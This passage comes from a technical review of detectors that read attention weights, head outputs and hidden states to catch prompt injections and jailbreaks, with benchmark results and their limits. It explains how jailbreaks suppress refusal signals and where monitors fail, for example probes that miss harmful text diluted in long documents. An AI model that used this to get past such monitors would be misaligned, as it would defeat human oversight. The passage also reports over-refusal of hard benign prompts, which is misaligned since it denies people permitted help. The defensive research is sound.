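The second re-test comes from Gupta and Tembey's comparison of internal signals, which used short structured prompts on two 2026 models. They repeated the original head selection, which kept 19 heads in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 12 in Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. The Qwen heads could come from only ten layers, because the model's other layers don't compute full attention. The effect that Hung and colleagues found in small 2024 models evidently still exists in larger and newer ones.

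Across all 2,000 attacks, however, Attention Tracker's AUROC was only 0.794 on Qwen and 0.707 on Gemma. An operator who wants to catch every injection, whether or not it works, would have done better with other internal signals. On Qwen, a probe trained to recognize that an agent had just read an injection reached 0.836, and on Gemma, a residual-stream probe for the presence of an injection reached 0.935.

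These overall figures are low partly because most of the attacks failed, and the detector is much worse at separating failed attacks from benign prompts than it is at separating successful ones. Only 40% of the attacks succeeded on Qwen and 28% on Gemma. On Gemma, the AUROC was 0.887 for successful attacks and 0.636 for failed ones. The same detector would therefore score much higher on a benchmark where nearly every attack works than on one where most fail. This may partly explain the near-perfect original results, since Hung and colleagues found that attack styles with higher success rates drew more attention away from the instruction.

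Gupta and Tembey used a language model to sort attacks into the two groups by whether the response materially followed the injected instruction. They had also replaced some failed attacks with stronger variants, 53 for Qwen and 234 for Gemma, so the success rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The two groups contain different attacks, so differences in wording or length could explain some of the gap.

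They also cite a concurrent study, BASIS, that points in the same direction. It trained separate attention probes to detect injections and to predict whether the model would follow them. The first probe detected injections with an AUROC of 1.000, but reached only 0.707 when used to predict which attacks would succeed. The probe trained on outcomes averaged 0.953.

The re-tests support the distraction effect on short inputs and its link to attack success. They also support the claim that the detector needs no extra run of the model, although extracting the weights takes additional memory. The AgentDojo test contradicts the claim that one set of heads works everywhere. The method is also not quite "training-free", the term Hung and colleagues use for it. Kawasaki and Lee point out that the 30 sentences and their attack versions are a training set, and the results depend on how closely that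 set resembles the traffic.

### Attention to the system prompt in a small model

Attention Tracker was designed for injections, where the instruction and the data come from different sources, but a jailbreak usually arrives in the user's own message. *AttentionDefense* (Siska and Sankaran, 2025) instead measures attention to the system prompt, the standing instructions that an application places before every user message. It is based on the idea that a jailbreak changes how the model attends to these instructions when it begins to answer.

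The check runs on a small stand-in model, so the operator doesn't need access to the protected model's weights. The small model reads the system prompt and the user's message and generates one token. For every head in the last layer, the detector collects the attention from this token to each token of the system prompt. A 20-token system prompt and a layer with 32 heads give 640 numbers. The detector rescales the numbers within each head and passes them to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Unlike Attention Tracker, the detector can learn from attention to particular words and doesn't depend on an attack always lowering the total attention to the system prompt.

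Siska and Sankaran, who work at Microsoft, trained the classifier on 1,400 published jailbreaks and 4,500 benign prompts written by GPT-4. They tested it on 269 known jailbreaks collected from public websites, 577 new ones generated by a group of cooperating language models, and 2,000 ordinary factual questions as benign prompts. They required a precision above 0.99, and only the random forest reached it out of the four classifiers they tried. F1 at this precision was as follows.

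| Detector | Known jailbreaks | Novel jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| AttentionDefense with Phi-2 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| AttentionDefense with Phi-3.5-mini | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random forest on OpenAI ada-2 text embeddings | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Random forest on Sentence Transformer embeddings | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4 without safety training, as a detector | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 with safety training, as a detector | 0.99 | 0.97 |

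An F1 of 0.86 at a precision of 0.99 means the detector caught about 76% of the jailbreaks. With Phi-3.5-mini it caught about 45%. The Phi-2 version did equally well on known and novel attacks, while the classifier using ada-2 embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) scored 0.18 lower on novel ones. The other embedding classifier scored only 0.02 lower, so the comparison doesn't show that text features in general fail on new attacks.

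The method would probably perform somewhat worse on real traffic than in these tests. The researchers compared system prompts using the novel jailbreaks themselves, which favors the prompt that happened to suit that set. The benign questions were also easy, such as asking for a film actor's current age. Hard benign prompts would give a better estimate of the false alarms an operator could expect.

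Phi-2 produced a better signal than Phi-3.5-mini, although it is older and smaller, with 2.7 billion parameters compared with 3.8 billion. Siska and Sankaran attribute this to safety training, since only Phi-2 is available without it. Phi-3.5-mini refused or gave another mitigated response to 41% of the novel jailbreaks, compared with 8% for Phi-2, but its attention to the system prompt showed no clear pattern. They conclude that fine-tuned models may be poor sources for this kind of detector.

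Two models are too few to establish that. Phi-2 and Phi-3.5-mini differ in more than safety training, and Attention Tracker works on models tuned to follow instructions. The choice of layers could also matter. AttentionDefense reads only the last layer, whereas Hung and colleagues found most of their useful heads in the first few layers or the middle ones. An operator choosing a stand-in model should therefore compare several candidates and layers rather than assume the newest model is best.

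The detector also depends on the exact wording of the system prompt. If the operator changes the prompt, the classifier needs new training data, because each number it takes as input corresponds to a particular token of the old prompt.

### How widely the attention spreads

Attention entropy measures how widely a token spreads its attention, regardless of which text receives it. For weights *a_j*, it is

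$$H = -\sum_j a_j \ln a_j$$

For the weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the first term contributes about 0.25 to the entropy and the other three about 0.23 each, for a total of 0.94 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The maximum for four tokens is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, when attention is spread evenly. If one token receives all the attention, the entropy is zero.

The maximum entropy grows with the number of tokens, so raw values for short and long prompts aren't comparable. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides by the maximum, which turns the 0.94 in the example into 0.68. It computes the entropy of each head and then averages the results, while *MirrorShield* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2025) averages the weights of all heads first. The order affects the result. If one head gives all its attention to the first of two tokens and another gives all its attention to the second, each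 has an entropy of zero, but their averaged weights are (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.69.

Even after this scaling, a fixed threshold on entropy is unreliable. Dang and colleagues explain that a benign prompt may naturally spread attention widely, which gives high entropy, while a malicious prompt that uses a short template or encoded instructions may concentrate attention and give low entropy.

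Both groups therefore compare the entropy with a reference for the same prompt. Pu and colleagues generate "mirrors", which are harmless prompts with a similar length and grammar. They divide the difference in entropy between two mirrors by the difference between the input and the first mirror. If the mirrors have entropies of 2.10 and 2.00 and the input has 2.60, the ratio is 0.10/0.50, or 0.2. The ratio should be close to 1 for a benign input, and the system treats a ratio below a threshold near 1 as suspicious. The method needs a separate model to write the mirrors and another to check them. It also depends on the choice of mirrors, because two with nearly equal entropy make the ratio small for almost any input.

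Dang and colleagues' defense, TERM, uses the prompt itself as the reference. It adjusts the model's internal updates during generation when attention becomes more spread out than it was at the end of the prompt. They compared how well six signals could identify jailbreaks on 3,600 unmodified runs of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each model received 650 jailbreak prompts from seven families and 550 benign prompts from XSTest and OKTest, two sets designed to provoke false refusals. They set every threshold on training data so that at most 5% of benign runs would trigger an alert within 32 steps. The table shows the average share of jailbreaks detected by a given step, where step 1 comes before the first output token.

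| Signal | Step 1 | Step 4 | Step 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated change in attention entropy, direction aligned | 41.8% | 64.9% | 77.3% |
| Attention entropy | 36.0% | 45.5% | 75.1% |
| Standardized change in attention entropy | 0.0% | 39.9% | 43.6% |
| Entropy of the next-token probabilities | 4.9% | 8.2% | 16.0% |
| One minus the highest next-token probability | 2.7% | 4.9% | 14.8% |
| Absolute change in attention entropy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% |

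Step 1 is the relevant column for a check on the input, because the later columns use tokens the model has already generated. At step 1, even the best signal missed more than half of the jailbreaks. Attention entropy was still far more informative than the model's uncertainty about its next token.

Plain attention entropy came second in this test despite the warning about fixed thresholds, but the researchers used training data to decide, for each model, whether high or low entropy should count as suspicious. An operator without labeled examples would have to guess which. The accumulated signal detected almost nothing when the researchers used the fixed assumption that higher values mean an attack. Only the version with its direction aligned, shown in the table, performed well.

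The choice of benign examples also affects the result. In a separate test on ten models, Dang and colleagues compared harmful requests with math word problems and found layers where the AUROC of attention entropy approached 1.0. When they replaced the math problems with harmless instructions, the AUROC in many layers fell to about 0.5 or below. A detector built on the first comparison may have learned to recognize math problems. Before relying on an entropy score, an operator should test it on benign requests that resemble the harmful ones in form and topic.

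### What attention weights can and cannot show

Attention weights are most useful for finding which text is influencing the model. With the infected CV, if the model's attention shifts from the recruiter's instruction to the data, the model is more likely to follow the hidden sentence, but not certain to.

Attention weights don't show whether the text the model attends to is harmful. When a user openly asks for dangerous information, the request, like one for a recipe, contains no second instruction to draw attention away from the first.

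AttentionDefense may not avoid this limit, even though a system prompt can tell the model not to produce harmful content. Siska and Sankaran tried such instructions alongside others that told the model to resist attempts to override it. The instructions about overriding mattered more for high precision. Their test also contained only jailbreaks and harmless questions, so it doesn't measure how well the detector handles plain harmful requests.

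Checking attention can also flag legitimate behavior. If a user asks an agent to follow the steps in a setup guide, the model has to attend to instructions in outside data to do so correctly. Gupta and Tembey cite results from the AgentDyn benchmark showing that defenses against injection can block helpful instructions of this kind. Whether a shift in attention is acceptable depends on what the user authorized. Judging whether the request itself is harmful requires evidence about its content, which head outputs may carry.

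## Checking what attention heads write into the model

Attention weights show which text a head attends to. The head's output also depends on what that text contains, so it may show that a request is harmful even when the prompt contains only one instruction. Yin and colleagues presented a detector based on this idea at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It measures how far each head's output points along the refusal direction, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones in the model's activations.

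### The refusal direction

To find the direction, Yin and colleagues use a method that Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. They run plainly harmful instructions and harmless ones through the model and record the residual-stream vector at the end of each instruction. At each layer they average the vectors in each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to a length of 1:

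$$r = \frac{\bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{benign}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{benign}} \rVert}$$

Real vectors have thousands of elements, but a two-element example shows the calculation. If the harmful average is (3, 5) and the benign average is (0, 1), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A validation set then determines which layer's direction to use.

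The name comes from Arditi and colleagues' finding that a model's refusals depend largely on this one direction. But the calculation contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones, so the direction could represent the harmful content, the decision to refuse, or both. The two can be separate inside a model. In *How to Make LLMs Safer?*, Chu, Sun and Weng identify "detection heads", which are highly sensitive to harmful prompts, and "refusal heads", which contribute to the model's tendency to reject them. An input check mainly needs the signal for harmful content, because a jailbreak works by preventing the refusal.

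A single refusal direction is also a simplification. Later work describes refusal as involving several directions, and Yin and colleagues present their direction as a first approximation.

### From head outputs to one score

For each head, the detector takes the dot product of the head's output at the end of the instruction with the refusal direction. With the direction (0.6, 0.8), an output of (2, 1) gives 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0, and an output of (−1, 0.5) gives −0.2. These raw values aren't comparable between heads, because some heads write larger vectors than others or point along the direction on every input. The detector therefore standardizes each value against benign prompts:

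$$z = \frac{s - \mu_B}{\sigma_B}, \qquad s = o \cdot r$$

Here *μ_B* and *σ_B* are the mean and standard deviation of the head's dot product on benign prompts. If the dot product averages 0.8 on benign prompts with a standard deviation of 0.4, a new input with a dot product of 2.2 has a standardized score of 3.5.

Many components don't distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones, so the next step is to select those that do. For each component, the researchers estimate the distribution of scores on harmful prompts and on benign prompts, and measure the area that the two curves share:

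$$\text{OVL} = \int \min\big(p_{\text{harmful}}(x),\, p_{\text{benign}}(x)\big)\, dx$$

This overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they share no values. Suppose 75% of benign prompts get a low score, 20% a medium one and 5% a high one, while for harmful prompts the shares are 5%, 15% and 80%. The overlap is the sum of the smaller share at each score level, 5% + 15% + 5%, or 0.25. The detector keeps components with an overlap below 0.3, so it would keep this component.

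For each new input, the detector then averages the *m* highest standardized scores among the selected components and flags the input if the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose three components have scores of 3.5, 2.5 and −1.5, and the threshold is 2. With *m* = 2, the average is 3.0 and the detector flags the input. With *m* = 3, the average is 1.5 and the detector does not flag it. Using only the highest scores prevents one very low score from offsetting the high ones.

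The drawback is that the highest scores on a benign input are also above average by chance. If 100 components had independent scores from a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of zero, the ten highest would average about 1.75. The threshold has to allow for this, so an operator who changes *m* has to set it again. For Gemma-2-9B, the detector averages 577 of 635 candidates and uses a threshold of 0.68. For Gemma-2-27B, it averages 38 of 952 and uses 4.99.

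Yin and colleagues' detector needs labeled examples to find the direction, select components and set the threshold, although they call it training-free. Attention Tracker also needs labeled examples.

### Which heads stay active during a jailbreak

The argument for reading heads separately is based on how they behave when a jailbreak succeeds. For Llama-3-8B, the researchers used 176 pairs of prompts, each consisting of a harmful request that the model refused and a jailbreak version that it answered. They compared head scores on both versions and on benign prompts, for the 416 heads up to the layer where they had found the refusal direction.

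Of these heads, 118 distinguished plain harmful requests from benign ones, with an overlap below 0.5. Under jailbreaks, 80 of them kept roughly the same distribution of scores as on the plain harmful requests. Another 21, mostly in the first four layers, had lower scores, and the remaining 17, mainly in layers 5 to 12, had higher scores. Llama-2-7B showed a similar pattern, with 43 stable heads, 20 with lower scores and 19 with higher scores.

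Intervention experiments support the idea that the suppressed heads help cause refusal, and suggest that the heads with higher scores supply part of the signal that persists in the middle layers. A preliminary analysis of Llama-3-70B found the same division between early and middle layers, but it used only 40 pairs because few attacks succeeded on that model.

The number of heads identified depends on the overlap cutoff. Llama-3-8B has 7 suppressed heads and 8 with higher scores at a cutoff of 0.4, and 45 and 51 at 0.6. Yin and colleagues say their main conclusions hold across this range, but an operator could not treat the 21 and 17 heads found at 0.5 as a fixed list of parts to monitor.

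The signal that persists during jailbreaks is also weaker than the signal on plain harmful requests. In the middle layers, average activity along the traced refusal direction during successful jailbreaks was about 72% of its level on plain harmful requests in Llama-3-8B and about 56% in Llama-2-7B. The comparison doesn't include benign prompts, which would also produce some activity, so it doesn't show how much of the remaining activity is specific to harmful content.

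Yin and colleagues also divided each head's score between the words of the original request and the words that the jailbreak added. The suppressed heads and the heads with higher scores responded about equally to the request itself. The added words caused the difference, lowering the suppressed heads' scores by about 1.5 standard deviations and raising the other heads' scores by about the same amount. The detector may therefore respond partly to the style of a jailbreak rather than the harm in the request. A test set should include benign prompts with similar framing, such as a story in which the model plays a character.

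Other studies have found that individual heads matter for safety. *Jailbreak Defense in LLM via Attention Head Analysis and Selective Intervention* (Arai, Shibahara and colleagues, 2025) compared activations on refused prompts and their successful variants to identify heads that influence whether the response is safe. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) found safety behavior concentrated in a few heads and proposed a training method that spreads it over more of them. Models trained this way resisted several common jailbreaks considerably better. This training would change which heads carry the signal, so an operator who used it would have to reselect the detector's components afterward.

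### Detection results

Yin and colleagues tested the detector on ten datasets of harmful and benign prompts, three of which contain jailbreaks and similar attacks. They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and benign prompts, and weight each dataset by its number of samples. The first column of scores in the table shows the results of using the model's own refusals as the detector.

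| Model that the detector reads | Model's own refusals | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.797 | 0.888 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.506 | 0.860 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.470 | 0.853 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.470 | 0.847 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.514 | 0.816 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.519 | 0.798 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.664 | 0.752 |

On the same data, WildGuard scored 0.880, Qwen3Guard 0.877, Llama Guard 4 0.666 and Llama Guard 3 0.599. With Llama-3-8B, the detector is level with the best guard models without running a second model. With the other six models, it scores lower than both WildGuard and Qwen3Guard. A larger model doesn't always give a better detector, since the score falls with size in the Gemma family.

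Comparing the detector with the models' own refusals gives strong evidence that the models contain usable information that their refusals don't reflect. On SALAD-Bench, one of the attack datasets, Gemma-2B's refusals scored 0.270 and the detector scored 0.976.

The small lead over WildGuard is less secure because two datasets dominate the weighted average. SALAD-Bench supplies 10,000 of the 25,481 samples (39%) and ToxicChat 5,083 (20%). The lead depends on ToxicChat, where the detector scored 0.804 and WildGuard 0.707. Without it, the published figures average about 0.91 for the detector and 0.92 for WildGuard. If SALAD-Bench is excluded instead, the detector and Qwen3Guard both average about 0.84.

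WildGuard also did better than the Llama-3-8B detector on all three attack datasets:

| Dataset | Detector on Llama-3-8B | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALAD-Bench | 0.964 | 0.970 | 0.932 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.943 | 0.978 | 0.912 |
| HarmBench-Adversarial | 0.891 | 0.922 | 0.836 |

The results show that signals inside a model can persist through many jailbreaks, but not that reading them detects jailbreaks better than a good text classifier does. They also don't show whether the two methods miss the same attacks, which matters more than which method is better when an operator plans to use both.

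### False alarms on harmless requests

Yin and colleagues describe the test datasets as balanced one to one between benign and harmful prompts, although three have an odd number of samples and so can only be approximately balanced. Real traffic contains a much smaller share of harmful requests, so a detector that scores well on these datasets can still flag mostly benign requests. A detector with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10% has an F1 of 0.90 on balanced data. If 100 of 10,000 requests were harmful, it would flag 90 harmful requests and 990 benign ones, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

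The threshold adds to this problem because Yin and colleagues chose it to maximize F1 on a validation set. That gives the best balance between errors for that set's mix of prompts but doesn't limit the false-positive rate. An operator who can tolerate few false alarms would need a higher threshold, and the published scores don't show how much recall would remain.

A separate test measured false alarms on OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a set of benign prompts that safety systems often refuse. With Llama-3-8B, the detector correctly passed 41.8% of these prompts (a specificity of 0.418) and flagged the other 58% or so. The table compares the detector with the model's own refusals and with two other methods that don't train a classifier.

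| Method | Specificity | Hard benign prompts flagged or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues' detector | 0.418 | 58% |
| Llama-3-8B's own refusals | 0.329 | 67% |
| CAST | 0.290 | 71% |
| GradientCuff | 0.053 | 95% |

The detector did better than these alternatives, but the comparison didn't include trained guard models such as WildGuard. These prompts are also much harder than ordinary traffic, so 58% isn't an estimate of the false alarm rate in an application.

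This result limits the detector's use as a second check. A whole-input screen tends to raise false alarms on this kind of prompt. If the screen passes its doubtful cases to the detector, which flags more than half of such prompts, the detector will confirm many of the screen's mistakes. The detector probably flags so many because the refusal direction carries over the model's own tendency to refuse too much, since Llama-3-8B refuses two-thirds of these prompts.

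### What the detector reads

In Yin and colleagues' formulas, the detector reads only attention heads, but the published settings give it 1,055 candidate components for Llama-3-8B. That model has 1,024 heads (32 in each of 32 layers), so at least 31 of the components must be something other than one reading from one head.

Two details in the paper could explain the extra components. The main text says the detector selects "observation positions", which could mean that it reads some heads at more than one token. The opening figure shows the refusal direction in feed-forward blocks as well as in heads. Anyone reimplementing the method should check the released code before relying on the formulas.

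The number of candidates is also surprising because the analysis of Llama-3's first 13 layers used the same overlap cutoff as the detector, 0.3, and kept only 33 of 416 heads. The detector has more candidates than the entire model has heads. The analysis traces the refusal direction back through earlier layers to get a separate version for each head, while the detector compares every output with the original direction, but it isn't clear that this difference accounts for such a large gap.

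The settings also weaken the link between the detector and the specialized heads. The value of *m* is 80% of the number of candidates for Qwen-7B, 83% for Llama-3-8B and 91% for Gemma-2-9B. Yin and colleagues say that *m* is typically much smaller than the number of candidates, which would mean that a few informative components are enough. That is true of Gemma-2-27B, where *m* is 4%. The Llama-3 detector averages 875 scores, so the 17 heads with higher scores can contribute only a small part of the result. Its accuracy seems to come from a signal spread widely through the model.

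These discrepancies limit what we can conclude from the detection scores, though they don't make the scores wrong. If the detector includes feed-forward outputs, its accuracy can't show that attention heads alone carry enough information.

### Attention outputs and hidden states, layer by layer

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, compared the two kinds of signal more directly. They tested how well the combined output of each layer's attention block separated jailbreaks from benign prompts, then did the same for the hidden state that the whole layer passes on, which also includes the feed-forward block's output. Unlike Yin and colleagues, they did not start from a refusal direction.

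A layer produces a vector at every position of every prompt, so the data form a three-way table, or tensor, indexed by prompt *n*, position *t* and vector element *k*. The researchers approximate this table by a sum of 20 simple patterns:

$$X_{n,t,k} \approx \sum_{q=1}^{20} a_{n,q}\, b_{t,q}\, c_{k,q}$$

Each pattern combines a profile over positions, *b*, with a profile over vector elements, *c*. The number *a* measures how strongly a prompt contains the pattern. A prompt of 500 tokens in a model with vectors of 4,096 elements produces about two million numbers per layer, and the decomposition reduces them to 20. A small classifier uses these 20 numbers to predict whether the prompt is a jailbreak. For a new prompt, the system projects the layer's activations onto the learned patterns.

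Kadali and Papalexakis repeated this for each layer of eight models, including base models, instruction-tuned models, and a version of Llama-3.1-8B without its safety behavior. F1 was high for both attention outputs and hidden states, and separation was already reliable in early layers. The paper plots the scores without listing them, so small differences between the two signals are hard to judge.

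Two results suggest that the classifier recognizes the style of a jailbreak more than the model's response to harm. The prompts can be separated early in the network, where activations are still close to the words themselves, and in base models that have never learned to refuse. A text classifier could use much of the same information. The eighth model, Mamba, has no attention layers, but its internal states also separated the prompts, so the signal doesn't depend on attention.

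The researchers also drew maps of attention weights, averaged over all heads and prompts, and subtracted the benign map from the jailbreak map. The differences were confined to certain regions of the map. The researchers interpret this as jailbreaks redirecting attention to particular instructions. The maps are a poor test of that interpretation because averaging over prompts combines different words at the same position. The prompts were also padded to a common length, so if the jailbreaks were longer on average, length alone could produce some of the difference.

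In the final experiment, the system skipped either a whole layer or only its attention block when that layer's classifier gave a jailbreak probability above 0.7. The test used 100 jailbreaks and 100 benign prompts on the Llama model without safety behavior.

| What the system skipped | Jailbreaks blocked | Benign prompts disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | 78 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| Attention blocks only | 61 of 100 | 8 of 100 |

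Kadali and Papalexakis conclude that hidden states capture more of the computation behind a jailbreak than attention does. But their experiment is weak evidence about detection. Skipping a whole layer removes both its attention block and its feed-forward block, so it would probably disrupt more answers even if both classifiers were equally accurate. They counted an incoherent answer to a jailbreak as a successful block. They also don't report how many jailbreaks failed on the unmodified model, so some of the blocked ones might have failed anyway.

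The test prompts weren't fully independent of the training data either. They came from the same public collection as the jailbreaks in the training set. The researchers describe the test set as held out, but its prompts could still resemble the training prompts through shared authors and templates. Nearly all the test prompts use plain-language instructions, such as role-play, and none were generated by optimization.

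### Prototypes built from hidden states

Some detectors use the model's hidden states without isolating what attention contributes. In *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026) take the vector for the prompt's last token after each layer's feed-forward block. They average these vectors over labeled examples to get two prototypes per layer, one for safe prompts and one for harmful prompts. A new prompt is suspicious if its vectors are closer to the harmful prototypes.

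The method measures closeness by Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much the vectors normally vary:

$$d(h, \mu_c) = \sqrt{(h - \mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h - \mu_c)}$$

Here *μ_c* is the prototype for one class, and *Σ* is a covariance matrix shared by both classes. Suppose a layer has two elements that vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 4, and the safe prototype is (0, 0) and the harmful one (3, 4). A new prompt gives (1, 4). By ordinary distance, it is closer to the harmful prototype, 2.0 away compared with 4.1. When the elements are independent, the method divides each difference by that element's standard deviation, which puts the prompt closer to the safe prototype, 1.4 away compared with 2.0. The difference of 4 in the second element counts for less because it is only one standard deviation, which is normal variation.

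Each layer converts its two distances into a probability of harm. The standard formula gives each class a weight of exp(−*d*²/2), which makes the probability of harm in the example about 27%. The formula printed in the paper omits the minus sign, which would give the more distant class the higher probability, so an implementation needs the standard version. The final score is a weighted combination of the layers, and training pushes most of their weights toward zero so that only the informative layers remain.

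Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained the method on WildGuardMix, the dataset published with WildGuard, and tested it on eight sets of prompts. On the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2, it averaged an F1 of 90.2 out of 100, compared with 88.9 for WildGuard, the best guard model. It scored 88.3 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, 87.6 on Mistral and 86.0 on Qwen3. Whether the method beats WildGuard therefore depends on the model it is applied to. Yin and colleagues' lead over the best guard model also depends on the choice of model.

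The method did much better on the hard benign prompts in its own tests than the head-output detector did on OR-Bench-Hard-1K. On XSTest, which mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that resemble them, the Llama version reached an F1 of 97.4, versus 95.3 for WildGuard. The researchers also report that it flagged only about 1% of the benign prompts in a separate test. These results don't include OR-Bench-Hard-1K, so we can't tell from them which method raises fewer false alarms on the same requests.

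### Whether head outputs add to the residual stream

In theory, reading heads separately can reveal signals that cancel out in the residual stream, which contains only the sum of what the heads and feed-forward blocks write. If one head writes +3 along the refusal direction and another writes −3, a detector that reads both heads still finds the +3, but one that measures this direction in the residual stream finds nothing. Yin and colleagues describe successful jailbreaks similarly, with some heads suppressed and others active.

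The argument is strongest against detectors that use a single direction. Two heads that cancel along the refusal direction will usually still differ in other directions, and a classifier that uses the whole vector can learn from those differences. Reading several layers also helps, because a signal that later layers cancel may still be visible in earlier ones. A detector that reads only attention heads would still miss the output of the feed-forward layers.

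The published results can't be compared directly because the detectors in the two papers use different models, datasets and training examples, and one paper reports macro-F1 while the other reports F1 for harmful prompts. Both papers test WildGuard, so its scores provide a rough common reference. The table shows how many points above or below WildGuard each detector scored on the five datasets that both papers clearly share.

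| Dataset | Head-output detector, Llama-3-8B | Multi-layer prototypes, Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | +3.6 | +0.6 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ToxicChat | +9.7 | −1.0 |
| WildGuardTest | −6.7 | 0.0 |
| WildJailbreak | −3.5 | −2.4 |

Neither method is consistently ahead. The prototypes have an advantage on WildGuardTest because their training examples come from the same dataset. The head-output detector's large lead on ToxicChat may depend partly on the metric and on how each paper prepared the data.

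An operator can also combine the refusal direction with a classifier on the full activations. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an activation as a combination of a few more specific features, to find features related to refusal. These features helped linear probes classify adversarial prompts that differed from the training examples. An operator may therefore be able to use what is known about refusal without reading hundreds of heads.

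A direct test would be to train the same classifier on head outputs, on the residual stream and on both, using the same model and prompts, and compare recall at a fixed false-positive rate on kinds of attack absent from the training set. Kadali and Papalexakis come closest, but they don't report results for both inputs together or at a fixed false-positive rate. For now, the residual stream is the better starting point, because it doesn't require selecting heads and the evidence for it is at least as good. Head outputs are worth adding if they catch attacks in the operator's own test set that a residual-stream probe misses.

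## Reading internal signals at service speed and on long inputs

Only a model's developer or someone hosting its open weights can read its internal signals directly, so a customer of a closed API needs a stand-in model. The stand-in has to process every input in full, so it must accept inputs as long as those the rented model accepts. One advantage is that the provider's updates don't change the stand-in's activations, although they may change how well it predicts the rented model's behavior.

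### The cost of getting the numbers out

Attention weights are awkward to collect because fast attention code never stores them all. It works through the tokens in blocks, keeps a running weighted sum of the value vectors, and discards the weights. To run Attention Tracker, Gupta and Tembey had to use "eager" attention code, which is slower but builds the full table of weights. Hybrid models also have layers with no such table, including most layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

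The table is large because every token has an entry for every position. For an 8,000-token prompt, one head has 64 million entries. At 2 bytes each, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads needs

$$8{,}000^2 \times 32 \times 32 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 131 \text{ GB}$$

Almost half of these entries are zeros because a token can't attend to later tokens, but eager code stores them anyway. Processing one layer at a time and discarding each layer's table afterward still takes about 4 GB.

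Attention Tracker uses only the last token's weights, which take 8,000 × 32 × 32 × 2 bytes, or about 16 MB. An operator can compute them separately by combining the last token's query vectors with the key vectors that the model already keeps for generation. This requires some custom code for each model but avoids building the full table.

Residual-stream probes don't have this problem, because the model must compute the residual stream to produce an answer. In a model with 4,096-element vectors, one layer's activations for the same prompt take about 66 MB, and a probe on the last token needs only 8 KB of them. A linear probe does 4,096 multiplications per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a model with 8 billion parameters. The model also computes head outputs, but standard software usually returns them already combined, so the operator has to capture them before that step.

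### Why averaging fails on long documents

The main reason to use probes on live traffic is that they need little compute, but a probe that works on short prompts can fail on long ones. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes on the residual stream halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Nearly all of the 3,175 training examples were short, while the test inputs included code collections averaging over 900,000 tokens.

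The simplest probe gives each token a score and averages the scores:

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

Suppose a probe flags an input when its average token score is above 0, and that a harmful 20-token passage scores 4 per token while ordinary text scores −0.5. In a 100-token prompt containing the passage, the average is (80 − 40)/100, or 0.4, so the probe flags it. In a 10,000-token document containing the same passage, the additional ordinary text lowers the average to (80 − 4,990)/10,000, or about −0.49, so the probe passes it.

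An attention probe reduces this dilution by learning which tokens should count most. It computes its own weights from the residual stream, using the same softmax function as the guarded model's attention layers, but it doesn't read that model's attention weights. If each harmful token gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 20 harmful tokens have 97% of the total weight in the 100-token prompt. In a 900,000-token document, the same 20 tokens have only 0.3%, so their signal is diluted again.

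Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax design replaces the average with a maximum. A small network first transforms each token's activation into a vector *y*, and each of the probe's heads then takes its highest score anywhere in the input:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{j}\,(v_h \cdot y_j)$$

Adding ordinary text can't lower this score but can raise it, because a longer document is more likely to contain a benign token with an unusually high score. If one ordinary token in 100,000 scores above the threshold, independently of the others, a probe with one head flags about 1% of benign 1,000-token prompts and almost every benign prompt of 900,000 tokens.

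The design they selected for further tests is a compromise that computes an attention-weighted average within each ten-token window and then takes the highest average. With equal weights, one stray token scoring 4 among nine scoring −0.5 gives a window average of −0.05, below the threshold. The 20-token harmful passage still gives 4.

### Results on Gemini

The table shows the percentage of errors for each kind of input. The comparison also includes Gemini 2.5 Flash as a separate classifier, prompted to judge the text.

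| Input | Mean probe | Attention probe | MultiMax | Rolling windows | Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Benign inputs flagged** | | | | | |
| Ordinary, short | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary, long | 0.5 | 0.0 | 7.8 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Hard benign, short | 11.4 | 10.1 | 4.7 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Hard benign, multi-turn | 8.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 11.5 | 19.7 |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | | |
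| Short | 13.7 | 10.0 | 15.3 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Long | 99.1 | 87.9 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
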